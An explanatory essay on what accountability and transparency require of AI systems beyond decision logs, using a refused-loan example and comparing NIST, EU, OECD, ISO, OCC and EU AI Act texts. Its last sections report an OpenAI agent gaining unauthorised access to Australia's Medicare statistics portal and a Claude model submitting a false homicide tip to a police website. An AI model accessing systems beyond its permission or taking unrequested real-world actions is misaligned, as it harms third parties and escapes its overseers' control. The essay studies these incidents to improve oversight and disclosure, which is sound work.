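# Accountability and Transparency as Criteria for Trustworthy AI: What They Require Beyond Decision Logs

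## What accountability and transparency mean in AI frameworks

Accountability and transparency appear in most official frameworks for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who need it. Accountability means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Many organisations try to satisfy both criteria with a decision log, a record of the system's inputs, outputs and versions, along with times and approvals. Such a log is useful, but it covers only part of each criterion.

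### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a scoring model to help decide who gets a loan. An applicant has an income of 40,000, spends 50% of it on debt payments and has been in the same job for two years. The model gives an approval score of 0.15, well below the bank's threshold of 0.5, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The log holds the time, the model version, the inputs, the score, the threshold and the officer's name.

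Someone who opens that log a year later can see when the bank scored the applicant and with which version of the model. They can also confirm that the refusal followed the bank's own rule, since 0.15 is below 0.5, and that a named officer signed it. If the applicant actually earned 60,000, the log helps to prove the mistake because it preserves the figure that went into the model.

The log does not show why the score was so low. Debt payments at half of income may be the reason, but that is a guess from general knowledge of lending. An explanation is an account of what in the input and the model produced the output, and a longer log would not necessarily contain one.

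The log also doesn't show whether the ground for refusal was acceptable. Suppose the two years in the job lowered the score. The bank might have good evidence that people with short tenure miss more payments, but it might also be penalising people who recently returned to work after an illness, which could raise legal questions. The bank owes a justification here, meaning an argument that the decision was right or lawful on the grounds the bank actually used. An explanation is not enough, because a bank can explain a decision that it cannot defend. The officer's name adds little, since it shows that somebody confirmed the refusal but not whether that person checked anything or had the power to decide otherwise.

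The applicant has a more practical worry, which is whether to pay off some debt and reapply, correct an error, or complain, and to whom. Redress means correcting a wrong decision and providing a remedy for the person it harmed. It requires someone with the authority to reopen the case, and keeping a log doesn't give anyone that authority.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

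*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that researchers who study accountability for algorithms draw widely on a definition by Mark Bovens. Bovens was writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and he wanted a test for whether officials who exercise public authority are subject to accountability at all. The word had become too vague to serve as a test, and Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

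The test describes a relationship between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. In the loan case, the actor is the bank, and the forum could be a complaints panel, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

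Each condition excludes something that people often call accountability. A bank that voluntarily publishes a report on its lending model for the general public is neither meeting an obligation nor answering to a particular forum. An applicant who demands reasons is seeking accountability, in the terms of *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, but does not yet have it, because the bank may comply, offer a partial change, deflect or refuse. Consulting borrowers' groups before introducing the model may be an excellent idea, but Bovens would class it as participation, because accountability concerns past conduct.

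Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because this possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The forum need not punish anyone, and may well approve of what it finds. Bovens also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally sanction anybody but still secure redress effectively. Sometimes another body applies the pressure, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

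The stricter view seems right for the loan. If a complaints panel can ask the credit department anything, but refusals are never overturned and the department never faces consequences, the panel does not hold the department accountable.

Under this definition, no amount of transparency constitutes accountability. Bovens treats open government and freedom of information as very important prerequisites because they can give a forum the information it needs, but they do not guarantee that any forum will examine it.

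Records have the same supporting role. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to record-keeping and conclude that any record may support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. They distinguish records from a system, which show how it ran, from records about a system, such as risk assessments, validation criteria and staff training manuals. The bank's log consists almost entirely of records from the system. A forum that wanted to know who set the threshold at 0.5, and on what evidence, would have to ask for records about the system.

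### NIST: what happened, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in 2023 as voluntary guidance. One part of the framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists characteristics of trustworthy systems, such as safety, security and privacy. "Accountable and transparent" (section 3.4) is also on the list, and NIST draws it as a vertical box alongside the others because it relates to all of them. "Explainable and interpretable" (section 3.5) is a separate characteristic.

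Section 3.4 states that "accountability presupposes transparency" but defines only transparency, as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the individuals who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information includes design decisions, training data, the structure of the model, its intended uses, and how, when and by whom deployment and use decisions were made. For the bank, this covers much more than the log. NIST also wants the information to suit the role and knowledge of whoever receives it, and a row of field names and decimals suits an auditor better than it suits the applicant.

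According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is either. NIST adds that people often need transparency to get redress for an incorrect output.

The section contains little on accountability itself. Its advice is that developers and deployers should consider adjusting their practices when the consequences are severe, for example when life and liberty are at stake, and that anyone who seeks accountability for an outcome should consider the roles of those involved. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality of an organisation or official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The section includes no such forum and no judgement, perhaps partly because a list of characteristics favours the virtue. The mechanism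 is easier to check, because an assessor can find out whether the bank has a complaints panel and whether that panel has ever reversed a refusal. It also rightly places the duty on the bank, which can face consequences, unlike a scoring model.

NIST divides the work among three terms:

- Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system.
- Explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision.
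- Interpretability can answer "why" the system made it, and what it means to the user.

Explainability, which answers "how", refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation. Interpretability, which answers "why", refers to the meaning of the system's output in the context of its designed purpose. For the loan, "what happened" is a score of 0.15, a threshold of 0.5 and a refusal. "How" is what the model did with the inputs to arrive at 0.15. "Why" is what that score means to a lender, for instance that applicants like this one tend to miss payments.

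NIST's "why" is easy to misread because applicants use the word differently. An applicant who asks "why was my score so low?" is mostly asking for what NIST classes as "how". One who asks "why should that count against me?" wants a justification, which none of the three terms covers. NIST's "why" concerns the meaning of an output, not whether the bank was right to act on it.

Other organisations do not divide the terms as NIST does. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) compares NIST's vocabulary with how researchers use the same words, based on the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each of 13 keywords. It reports that Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability are nearly the reverse of NIST's, and that some researchers treat the two as synonyms. A buyer who sees "interpretable" in a supplier's brochure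 should therefore ask what the supplier can show.

Version 1.0 is still the edition to cite, although NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December 2026.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. President Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the older term on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order makes "super intelligence" the preferred term in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) and leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, and noted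 that "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In a federal document about bank lending, "SI" refers to AI in the ordinary sense rather than to this hypothetical intellect.

### Where the European and OECD texts draw the lines

A High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, wrote the European Union's guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group later turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist.

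Transparency and accountability are two of the group's seven requirements. The passage on transparency, which PANELFIT's *Transparency* quotes, ties it to a "principle of explicability" and extends it to "the data, the system and the business models". Including business models is unusual, and would extend transparency to the bank's reasons for automating loan decisions at all. The group placed traceability, explainability and communication under transparency. Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the data, model version, settings and human decisions behind it. Communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

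The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019 and revised on 3 May 2024, combines transparency and explainability in a single principle. Under this principle, those who build or run AI systems should foster a general understanding of them and make people aware when they are interacting with one. "Where feasible and useful", they should give plain information on the data, factors or logic that led to an output. They should also give people adversely affected by an output the information they need to challenge it.

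The words "where feasible and useful" qualify the duty to explain but not the duty to enable a challenge. On the natural reading, a bank that found its model too complicated to explain would still owe a refused applicant enough information to contest the refusal. The whole principle is subject to context and the state of the art, however, so the difference in wording is not conclusive.

In 2024 the OECD also expanded its text on traceability and moved it into the accountability principle. The European group had put traceability under transparency.

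| | NIST framework 1.0 | EU expert group, 2019 | OECD principles, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of outputs | A separate characteristic | Part of transparency | In one principle with transparency |
| Traceability | Data provenance can assist both criteria | Part of transparency | Part of accountability |
| Challenge and redress | Transparency is often necessary for redress | Redress is part of accountability | Information for a challenge comes under transparency |
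| Content of accountability | No definition in section 3.4 | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, handling of trade-offs, redress | Responsibility for proper functioning and for the other principles, according to role |

Suppose the bank hands over its log and a full description of the model but doesn't explain the 0.15. Under NIST's definition, it could fairly claim to be transparent, and the missing explanation would count as a failure of explainability. Under the European guidelines, explanation is part of transparency, so the bank would fall short on transparency itself. The difference matters little to someone who applies either framework in full, since both include explanation among their criteria. It matters when a contract or company policy uses only the word "transparent" without specifying whose definition applies.

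Of the three texts, the European group's comes closest to Bovens's relation between actor and forum, because it includes audit and redress. But none of the three names the body that would question the bank about this applicant, and none is binding law that could give such a body its powers. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on large language models, adds standards of judgement to the actor, the forum, the process of explanation and the consequences, and requires all five for accountability. NIST, the European group and the OECD mostly supply standards, so the forum has to come from law, from supervision or from the bank's own organisation.

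For a national bank in the United States, one such forum is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises it. The OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "SI", including in credit decisions. The framework has components on accountability, documentation and independent challenge. An examiner can ask the bank who set the threshold and on what evidence. But examiners mainly look at a bank's practice as a whole, so the applicant with the score of 0.15 would still need someone with the authority to reopen an individual refusal.

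## Turning the two criteria into requirements that can be checked

A bank that promises to be "accountable and transparent" has not yet promised anything an assessor could catch it failing to do. To turn the promise into a test, the bank can work through five steps:

1. List the people who need to know something about a loan decision or may want to challenge it.
2. Write down the question each of them will ask.
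3. Name the evidence that would answer it.
4. Name the person who must produce that evidence.
5. Set the time by which it must exist.

Each requirement also needs a pass condition that states what the assessor must find. If no finding could count as a failure, the bank has only restated the principle.

An internal auditor will want to know who chose the threshold of 0.5 and why. The auditor should find the answer in a report on how many borrowers defaulted at different scores, together with a dated approval. The bank could make its head of credit risk responsible for both documents and require them before the model scores its first applicant. To pass, the approval might have to compare expected defaults and refusals at 0.5 with those at 0.4 and 0.6. An auditor can then check whether the approval exists, was given on time and includes the comparison.

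It helps to start with the people, because a team that starts with the evidence tends to list whatever its systems already store and ends up specifying a log.

How strict a condition should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The OCC notes in its examiner framework that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, the bank can't justify a loose test by saying that its scoring model is simple.

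### Existing lists of questions and controls

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that the European expert group published in July 2020, consists mainly of questions. On transparency, the group asks whether an organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision, keeps adequate logs, explains decisions to users, and surveys users to find out if they understand. On accountability, the questions cover audits by independent third parties, a way for outsiders to report risks and biases, and redress where a system can harm individuals.

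These are good prompts, but ALTAI contains no pass conditions, so an organisation can answer "yes" to most of them and stop there. The question about explanations is also ambiguous, because it concerns "users", and the user of a scoring model is arguably the loan officer. A bank could therefore answer "yes" if it explained the 0.15 to its officer and sent the applicant a form letter.

NIST offers suggested actions instead. Its playbook, an online companion to version 1.0 of the framework, has an entry for each outcome that the framework describes. Three entries bear directly on the two criteria:

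- **GOVERN 2.1** concerns roles. An organisation should document who is responsible for managing AI risks and make this clear to everyone involved. NIST suggests putting development and testing under separate management, so that the team that built a model does not also decide whether it passed.
- **MEASURE 2.8** concerns risks to transparency and accountability. The suggestions include audit logs, but also figures on how often staff override the system, how many complaints arrive and how long the organisation takes to respond.
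- **MEASURE 2.9** concerns explaining, validating and documenting the model. NIST suggests trying out explanations before deployment on the people who will receive them, including people whom the decisions affect.

This comes closer to evidence than ALTAI does, because an assessor can ask the bank for the number of overrides and check whether it has one. But NIST does not specify how many overrides would be reassuring, and it presents the playbook as voluntary suggestions to choose from. The bank still has to add the owner, the deadline and the pass condition.

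An organisation that wants a certificate from an outside auditor can use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities and authorities, assess the impact of its systems, control its documents, audit itself and correct failures. An annex adds reference controls, including event logs kept at least while a system is in use, a process for reporting concerns, and a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. The organisation may leave out a control but must record why.

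ISO/IEC counts as an "interested party" anyone who can "perceive itself to be affected by a decision", so the refused applicant qualifies even if the refusal was correct. A bank that adopts the control on adverse impacts must therefore give this applicant a way to report a problem, but it need not give anyone the power to reopen the case.

A certificate would show that the bank runs its processes as the standard requires, but not that it decided any particular application correctly. ISO/IEC describes the benefit modestly, saying that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

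The transparency taxonomy ISO/IEC 12792 (*Information technology*, 2025) provides the longest list of information to disclose. It has four levels: the context around the system, the system, the model and the datasets. "Logging and storing" is one of eight technical characteristics at the system level, along with others such as production data and configuration management. The taxonomy also has separate headings for intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, the origin of the data and its biases. A contract drafter can use it to specify what a supplier must hand over, instead of writing "the system shall be transparent".

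The ISO/IEC definition of transparency is also slightly stricter than NIST's, which requires only that information be available. Under the ISO/IEC definition, stakeholders must "receive relevant information about the system". A bank could make a model description available on an obscure page of its website without the applicant ever receiving it. Receipt is the better test for the loan, since few applicants would know which document to look for.

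### What US bank examiners look for

The OCC's framework of November 2026 has sixteen components, including separate ones for "Governance & Accountability", "Documentation & Auditability" and "Reporting & Transparency". It groups accountability and reporting under oversight, which concerns who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. It puts documentation under assurance, which concerns evidence that controls continue to work. So a bank could have excellent documentation and still have a gap in accountability.

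Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's components on governance and accountability and on reporting and transparency. Under the first, the board and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of super intelligence (SI). A complete inventory and authority to approve systems at important stages may support this. The second component mostly covers reports from the bank's staff to its leadership on matters such as incidents, significant changes and remediation for customers, but it also includes notices that laws or contracts require. A bank could therefore do well on transparency in this sense while telling applicants very little.

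According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC also does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework or intend it to set enforceable standards. In a footnote, the OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative systems, which produce text or other content, and to agentic systems, which take actions. The scoring model in the loan case is neither, and for such models the OCC points to Bulletin 2026-13, its guidance on model risk, which also sets no enforceable standards. An examiner who asks who chose the threshold of 0.5 would therefore more naturally work from that bulletin.

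*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, with questions about governance, suppliers and "kill switches" for shutting a system off. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. Such lists are not binding, but they help a bank predict what an examiner will want to see.

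*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, contains the best single question in this material: could a bank name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human", without making a phone call first? This pass-or-fail test works equally well for a scoring model.

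### The dates in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, several of these requirements will become legal duties. The EU AI Act treats the evaluation of creditworthiness as a high-risk use, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service. These duties include keeping technical documentation, providing for record-keeping, writing instructions for use and designing the system for human oversight. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a model can take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the model or puts its own brand on it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

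The loan officer's signature probably does not exempt the bank from these rules. Latham & Watkins explain that the Act exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task for an assessment, but not if they profile individuals. A score that rates a person's reliability from income, debts and job history looks very much like profiling.

The duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring originally had a start date of 2 August 2026. Legislators moved it with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates as they now stand:

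- **2 August 2026:** general date of application, with exceptions.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for the high-risk uses that Annex III of the Act lists, including credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as machinery and toys.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. On a plain reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text of *Article 113*, which sets the application dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

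It is less clear whether the right has any effect yet. It depends on the system being high-risk, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk, Article 6(2), has been postponed. One could argue that Article 86 already covers the systems in Annex III, or that it covers nothing until 2 December 2027. A bank would be prudent to assume that the right already applies. An applicant refused credit this winter would do better not to rely on it alone and to look for rights under other laws as well.

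A major reason for the postponement was the lack of standards for checking compliance. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal for this purpose, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

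The draft EN 18229 has separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The transparency part, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft on human oversight is DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (September 2026). The division suggests that the drafters do not expect a good log to cover transparency or human oversight.

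Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, the amendment mostly gives the bank more time to do much the same work. Some of that work cannot be postponed. If the bank chooses its threshold this month and nobody writes down the reasons, it cannot produce an honest record of them in December 2027.

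### Ten requirements for the loan

The table applies the five steps to the refused loan. The sample sizes, deadlines and pass marks are illustrative, and a real bank would set its own. Someone outside the lending department draws the sample of 50 refusals. In the table, "faithfulness" means the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

| Who asks, and what | Evidence | Owner and deadline | Pass condition | Log alone enough? |
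|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor: which inputs, model version and threshold led to the refusal? | Log entry | Head of model operations, at scoring | All 50 entries are complete, and each result follows from its score and threshold | Yes |
| Auditor: who confirmed the refusal, and when? | Log entry | Head of lending, at confirmation | All 50 entries show a named officer and a time | Yes |
| Applicant: did the bank use my correct income? | Log entry and payslips | Head of lending, before scoring | Income matches the payslips in all 50 cases | In part |
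| Examiner: who chose 0.5, and why? | Validation report and approval | Head of credit risk, before launch | A named person approved 0.5 after comparing it with two alternatives | No |
| Applicant: why was my score so low? | Explanation and a test of its faithfulness | Head of modelling, with the refusal | When testers change the factors in the explanation, the score moves as it predicts | No |
| Applicant: why should two years in a job count against me? | Default rates by job tenure and a legal review | Head of compliance, before launch | A reviewer outside the modelling team accepts the argument, including for people returning from illness | No |
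| Auditor: could the officer have decided otherwise? | Written authority, override figures and interviews | Head of lending, every quarter | Officers can depart from the score without permission, and the bank has looked into any officer who never does | In part |
| Applicant: did a model play a part, and what can I do now? | Refusal letter | Head of customer service, with the refusal | At least 16 of 20 test readers can say how to challenge the decision | No |
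| Applicant: who can reopen my case? | Complaints panel's written powers and case files | Head of complaints, within 30 days of a complaint | The panel can reverse refusals, and did so in a test case with a planted error | No |
| Ombudsman: what changed after a refusal proved wrong? | Record of repairs and new decisions | Chief risk officer, within 90 days of the reversal | The bank has fixed the cause and reopened other refusals with the same fault | No |

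A log alone satisfies two of the ten requirements and helps with two more. The count means little in itself, because a bank could split the contents of its log into a dozen requirements and get a much better score.

In the two partial cases, the log contains only some of the evidence an auditor needs. It records the applicant's income but has no payslips to check the figure against. A log with both the model's recommendation and the officer's decision shows how often they differ. But an officer who agreed with the model's refusals 400 times in a row may have checked every case and found the refusals sound, or may have checked none, and the auditor has to talk to the officer to find out which.

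The requirement on job tenure is the hardest to write, because someone has to judge whether a ground for refusal is acceptable, and a pass condition cannot replace that judgement. The bank can only specify who makes the judgement, what material they use and their deadline.

### Whether checklists only reward paperwork

A sceptic will say that organisations produce whatever their assessors test for, and that documents are the easiest thing to test. The bank in the example could fill every row of the table with signed forms while its officers confirm each refusal after four seconds. Recent US experience lends this some support. Bank examiners came to use the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk as a compliance checklist, and criticised banks for gaps such as missing validation documents. The regulators have since replaced it with broad principles, and the new guidance states that non-compliance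 will not lead to supervisory criticism.

The usual reply is that regulators can't enforce a principle until someone has turned it into a test, and Europe's experience supports this. The EU put its duties for high-risk AI systems into law in 2024, then postponed them partly because the standards needed to check compliance were not ready. The new American approach may run into the same difficulty, since an examiner who finds no record of who chose the threshold now has weaker grounds for faulting the bank than before.

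The reply is more convincing, because a bank can fix a bad test, while an applicant can do very little with an undefined principle. But the sceptic is right that many pass conditions only require a document to exist. A better condition makes the assessor test the process, for example by submitting a complaint about a refusal based on a deliberately wrong income and seeing whether the panel reverses it. The assessor learns more this way than by reading the panel's procedures.

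Quotas are risky for a similar reason. If the bank required its officers to override 2% of scores, they would override 2%, whether or not those scores were wrong. The table therefore sets no minimum number of overrides. Instead, the bank is to look into officers who never override the model.

Tests of this kind are harder to run than a review of documents. They take staff time, and testers must keep planted errors out of real customers' files. They also need an assessor whom the head of lending cannot overrule, because the most likely response to an embarrassing result is to argue that the test was unfair.

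## Deciding who must answer, to whom, and with what consequences

The ten requirements for the refused loan assume that the bank already has an owner for the model, a complaints panel and deadlines, but somebody has to set these up. The bank first names an owner, then names a body that can question the owner, and then decides what that body may do. After that, it sets deadlines for reporting failures and creates a way for applicants to get a refusal changed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, similarly asks organisations to record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

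### An owner who can stop the system

The owner should be one person with written authority to change the 0.5 threshold, return to an earlier version of the model or withdraw it. The head of credit risk could fill this role, but the loan officer could not, because an officer can override only individual scores.

If the bank names a committee instead, each member can reasonably assume that another is watching the model. If it names someone too junior, the problem stays hidden until that person tries to act and has to ask the head of lending for permission, who has a sales target to meet. A drill exposes both faults. On an ordinary working day, an assessor asks the owner to suspend the model for an hour and send applications to manual review, and if the owner has to get permission first, the bank has named the wrong person.

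A badly chosen owner may also take the blame for other people's decisions. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator had little control over what happened but takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea applies even though the driver was partly to blame, because it requires only that the people who designed the arrangement escape the consequences.

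The bank's log records the officer's name on every refusal, but it may not record who chose the threshold. An assessor can spot this gap in advance by comparing the people named in the log with the people who could have changed the outcome. If the two lists barely overlap, the officers are likely to take the blame.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

Even a well-chosen owner may be unable to answer questions about a model the bank bought. The bank, as deployer, owes the applicant an answer, but the supplier knows what data went into the model and how it changed last spring. The supplier's own suppliers may hold some of the evidence.

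The problem of "many hands" is that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others were treating faults as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning.

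Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to a newer way of blaming the computer, which is to explain a failure by the system's "autonomous" behaviour. This seems to account for the failure without identifying anyone responsible, even though people set the system's permissions and authorised its use.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adds the idea of an "accountability horizon", beyond which an organisation cannot see who else contributes to its system. The bank knows its supplier but may not know who hosts the model or who sold the training data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers still have relatively little documentation of how these organisations depend on one another.

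Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds behind a particular result. A bank could then prove that an applicant scored 0.15 but not which model produced the score.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as one reason the user may not know about a risk. The supplier may also be unaware of it, or it may arise only when several products work together. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. On that basis, the supplier would answer for training data with too few people who had returned from illness, and the bank would answer for the threshold.

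That is a sensible way for the two companies to divide the cost, but it is unfair to the applicant, who cannot be expected to work out which of them caused the 0.15. The bank should answer to the applicant for the whole decision and recover the supplier's share afterwards.

To do so, it needs rights against the supplier, which it should secure before it signs. The periods in the table are illustrative.

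| What the bank may need to do | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Show which model produced a score | The supplier attaches a version number to every score and keeps each version in working order for as long as applicants can complain |
| Test an explanation of the score | The bank may run altered applications through that version |
| Keep control of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change that could move scores, and the bank may postpone it |
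| Learn of a fault | The supplier tells a named person at the bank within 72 hours of finding one, and lists the affected scores |
| Answer an examiner or ombudsman | The supplier provides documents and staff for questioning, and binds its own suppliers to do the same |
| Put decisions right | The bank may suspend the model without penalty, and the supplier helps to rescore affected applicants and shares the cost |

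A contract term can fail unnoticed, so the bank should test its rights before it has a dispute. It could pick one refusal from six months ago and ask the supplier to reproduce the score. If the supplier passes the request to its lawyers, the bank learns that the term may not work in practice.

A small bank may not be able to get these terms from a large supplier. It can still keep its own copies of inputs and outputs, and run the same 50 invented applications through the model every week. If their scores move, something has changed, whether or not the supplier mentioned it. These checks don't show the bank how the model produces its scores. A bank that can get neither the evidence nor the right to test should not use the model to refuse people.

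### A body that can question the owner

Different forums suit different questions. An internal complaints panel can reopen a refusal quickly. An ombudsman is independent of the bank, a regulator can look for patterns across thousands of applicants, and a court can give a binding ruling on the law. A bank will usually need its own panel and a clear path to at least one outside body.

*Beyond accuracy* accepts that the same public body may justify an assessment and scrutinise it. This can work if different people do the two jobs, but it won't work at the bank if the head of lending appoints the panel and decides its members' bonuses. A panel that never reverses a refusal is a warning sign, though the refusals could also have been sound. The planted error in the previous section's table helps to distinguish these cases.

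The panel's written powers should let it:

- obtain records and question staff, including the supplier's;
- require an answer from the owner by a fixed date;
- set a refusal aside and order a new decision;
- make the owner look for other applicants with the same problem;
- go to the board if the owner ignores it.

An Australian inquiry shows what questioning can achieve without direct power to impose a remedy. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later appeared before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He apologised and described new internal safeguards, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company admitted that its initial responses "fell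 short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Such a committee can summon, question and criticise, but it cannot fine a company or order it to repair anything. Consequences have to come through government and parliament, and the incident has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. This form of accountability is slow and indirect. It also depended on disclosure, because the committee could not have asked about an incident nobody in Australia knew about.

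### Deadlines for finding and reporting a failure

For almost three months nobody there did. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out as a timeline, give the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after a retrospective review | 54 |
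| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
| 19 September | Word has reached the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials, nine days after the email | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still thought the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

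"Late notice" covers several failures here, and each needs its own remedy. Better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency, and a legal deadline addresses that delay. A named contact would have saved the day lost in the inbox. The rest of the delay arose inside the Australian government, and no duty on OpenAI could have shortened it.

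In the second case, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

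The police had been unaware of the tip until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police therefore had a record of the event for all 81 days without knowing about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, though the impact was limited partly because the spam filter caught the tip.

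Incidents are detected late partly because there are so many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. The search missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of that incident, but staff found them only in August, while assembling material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

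OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded the notice deadlines set by two US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, effective 1 January 2027.

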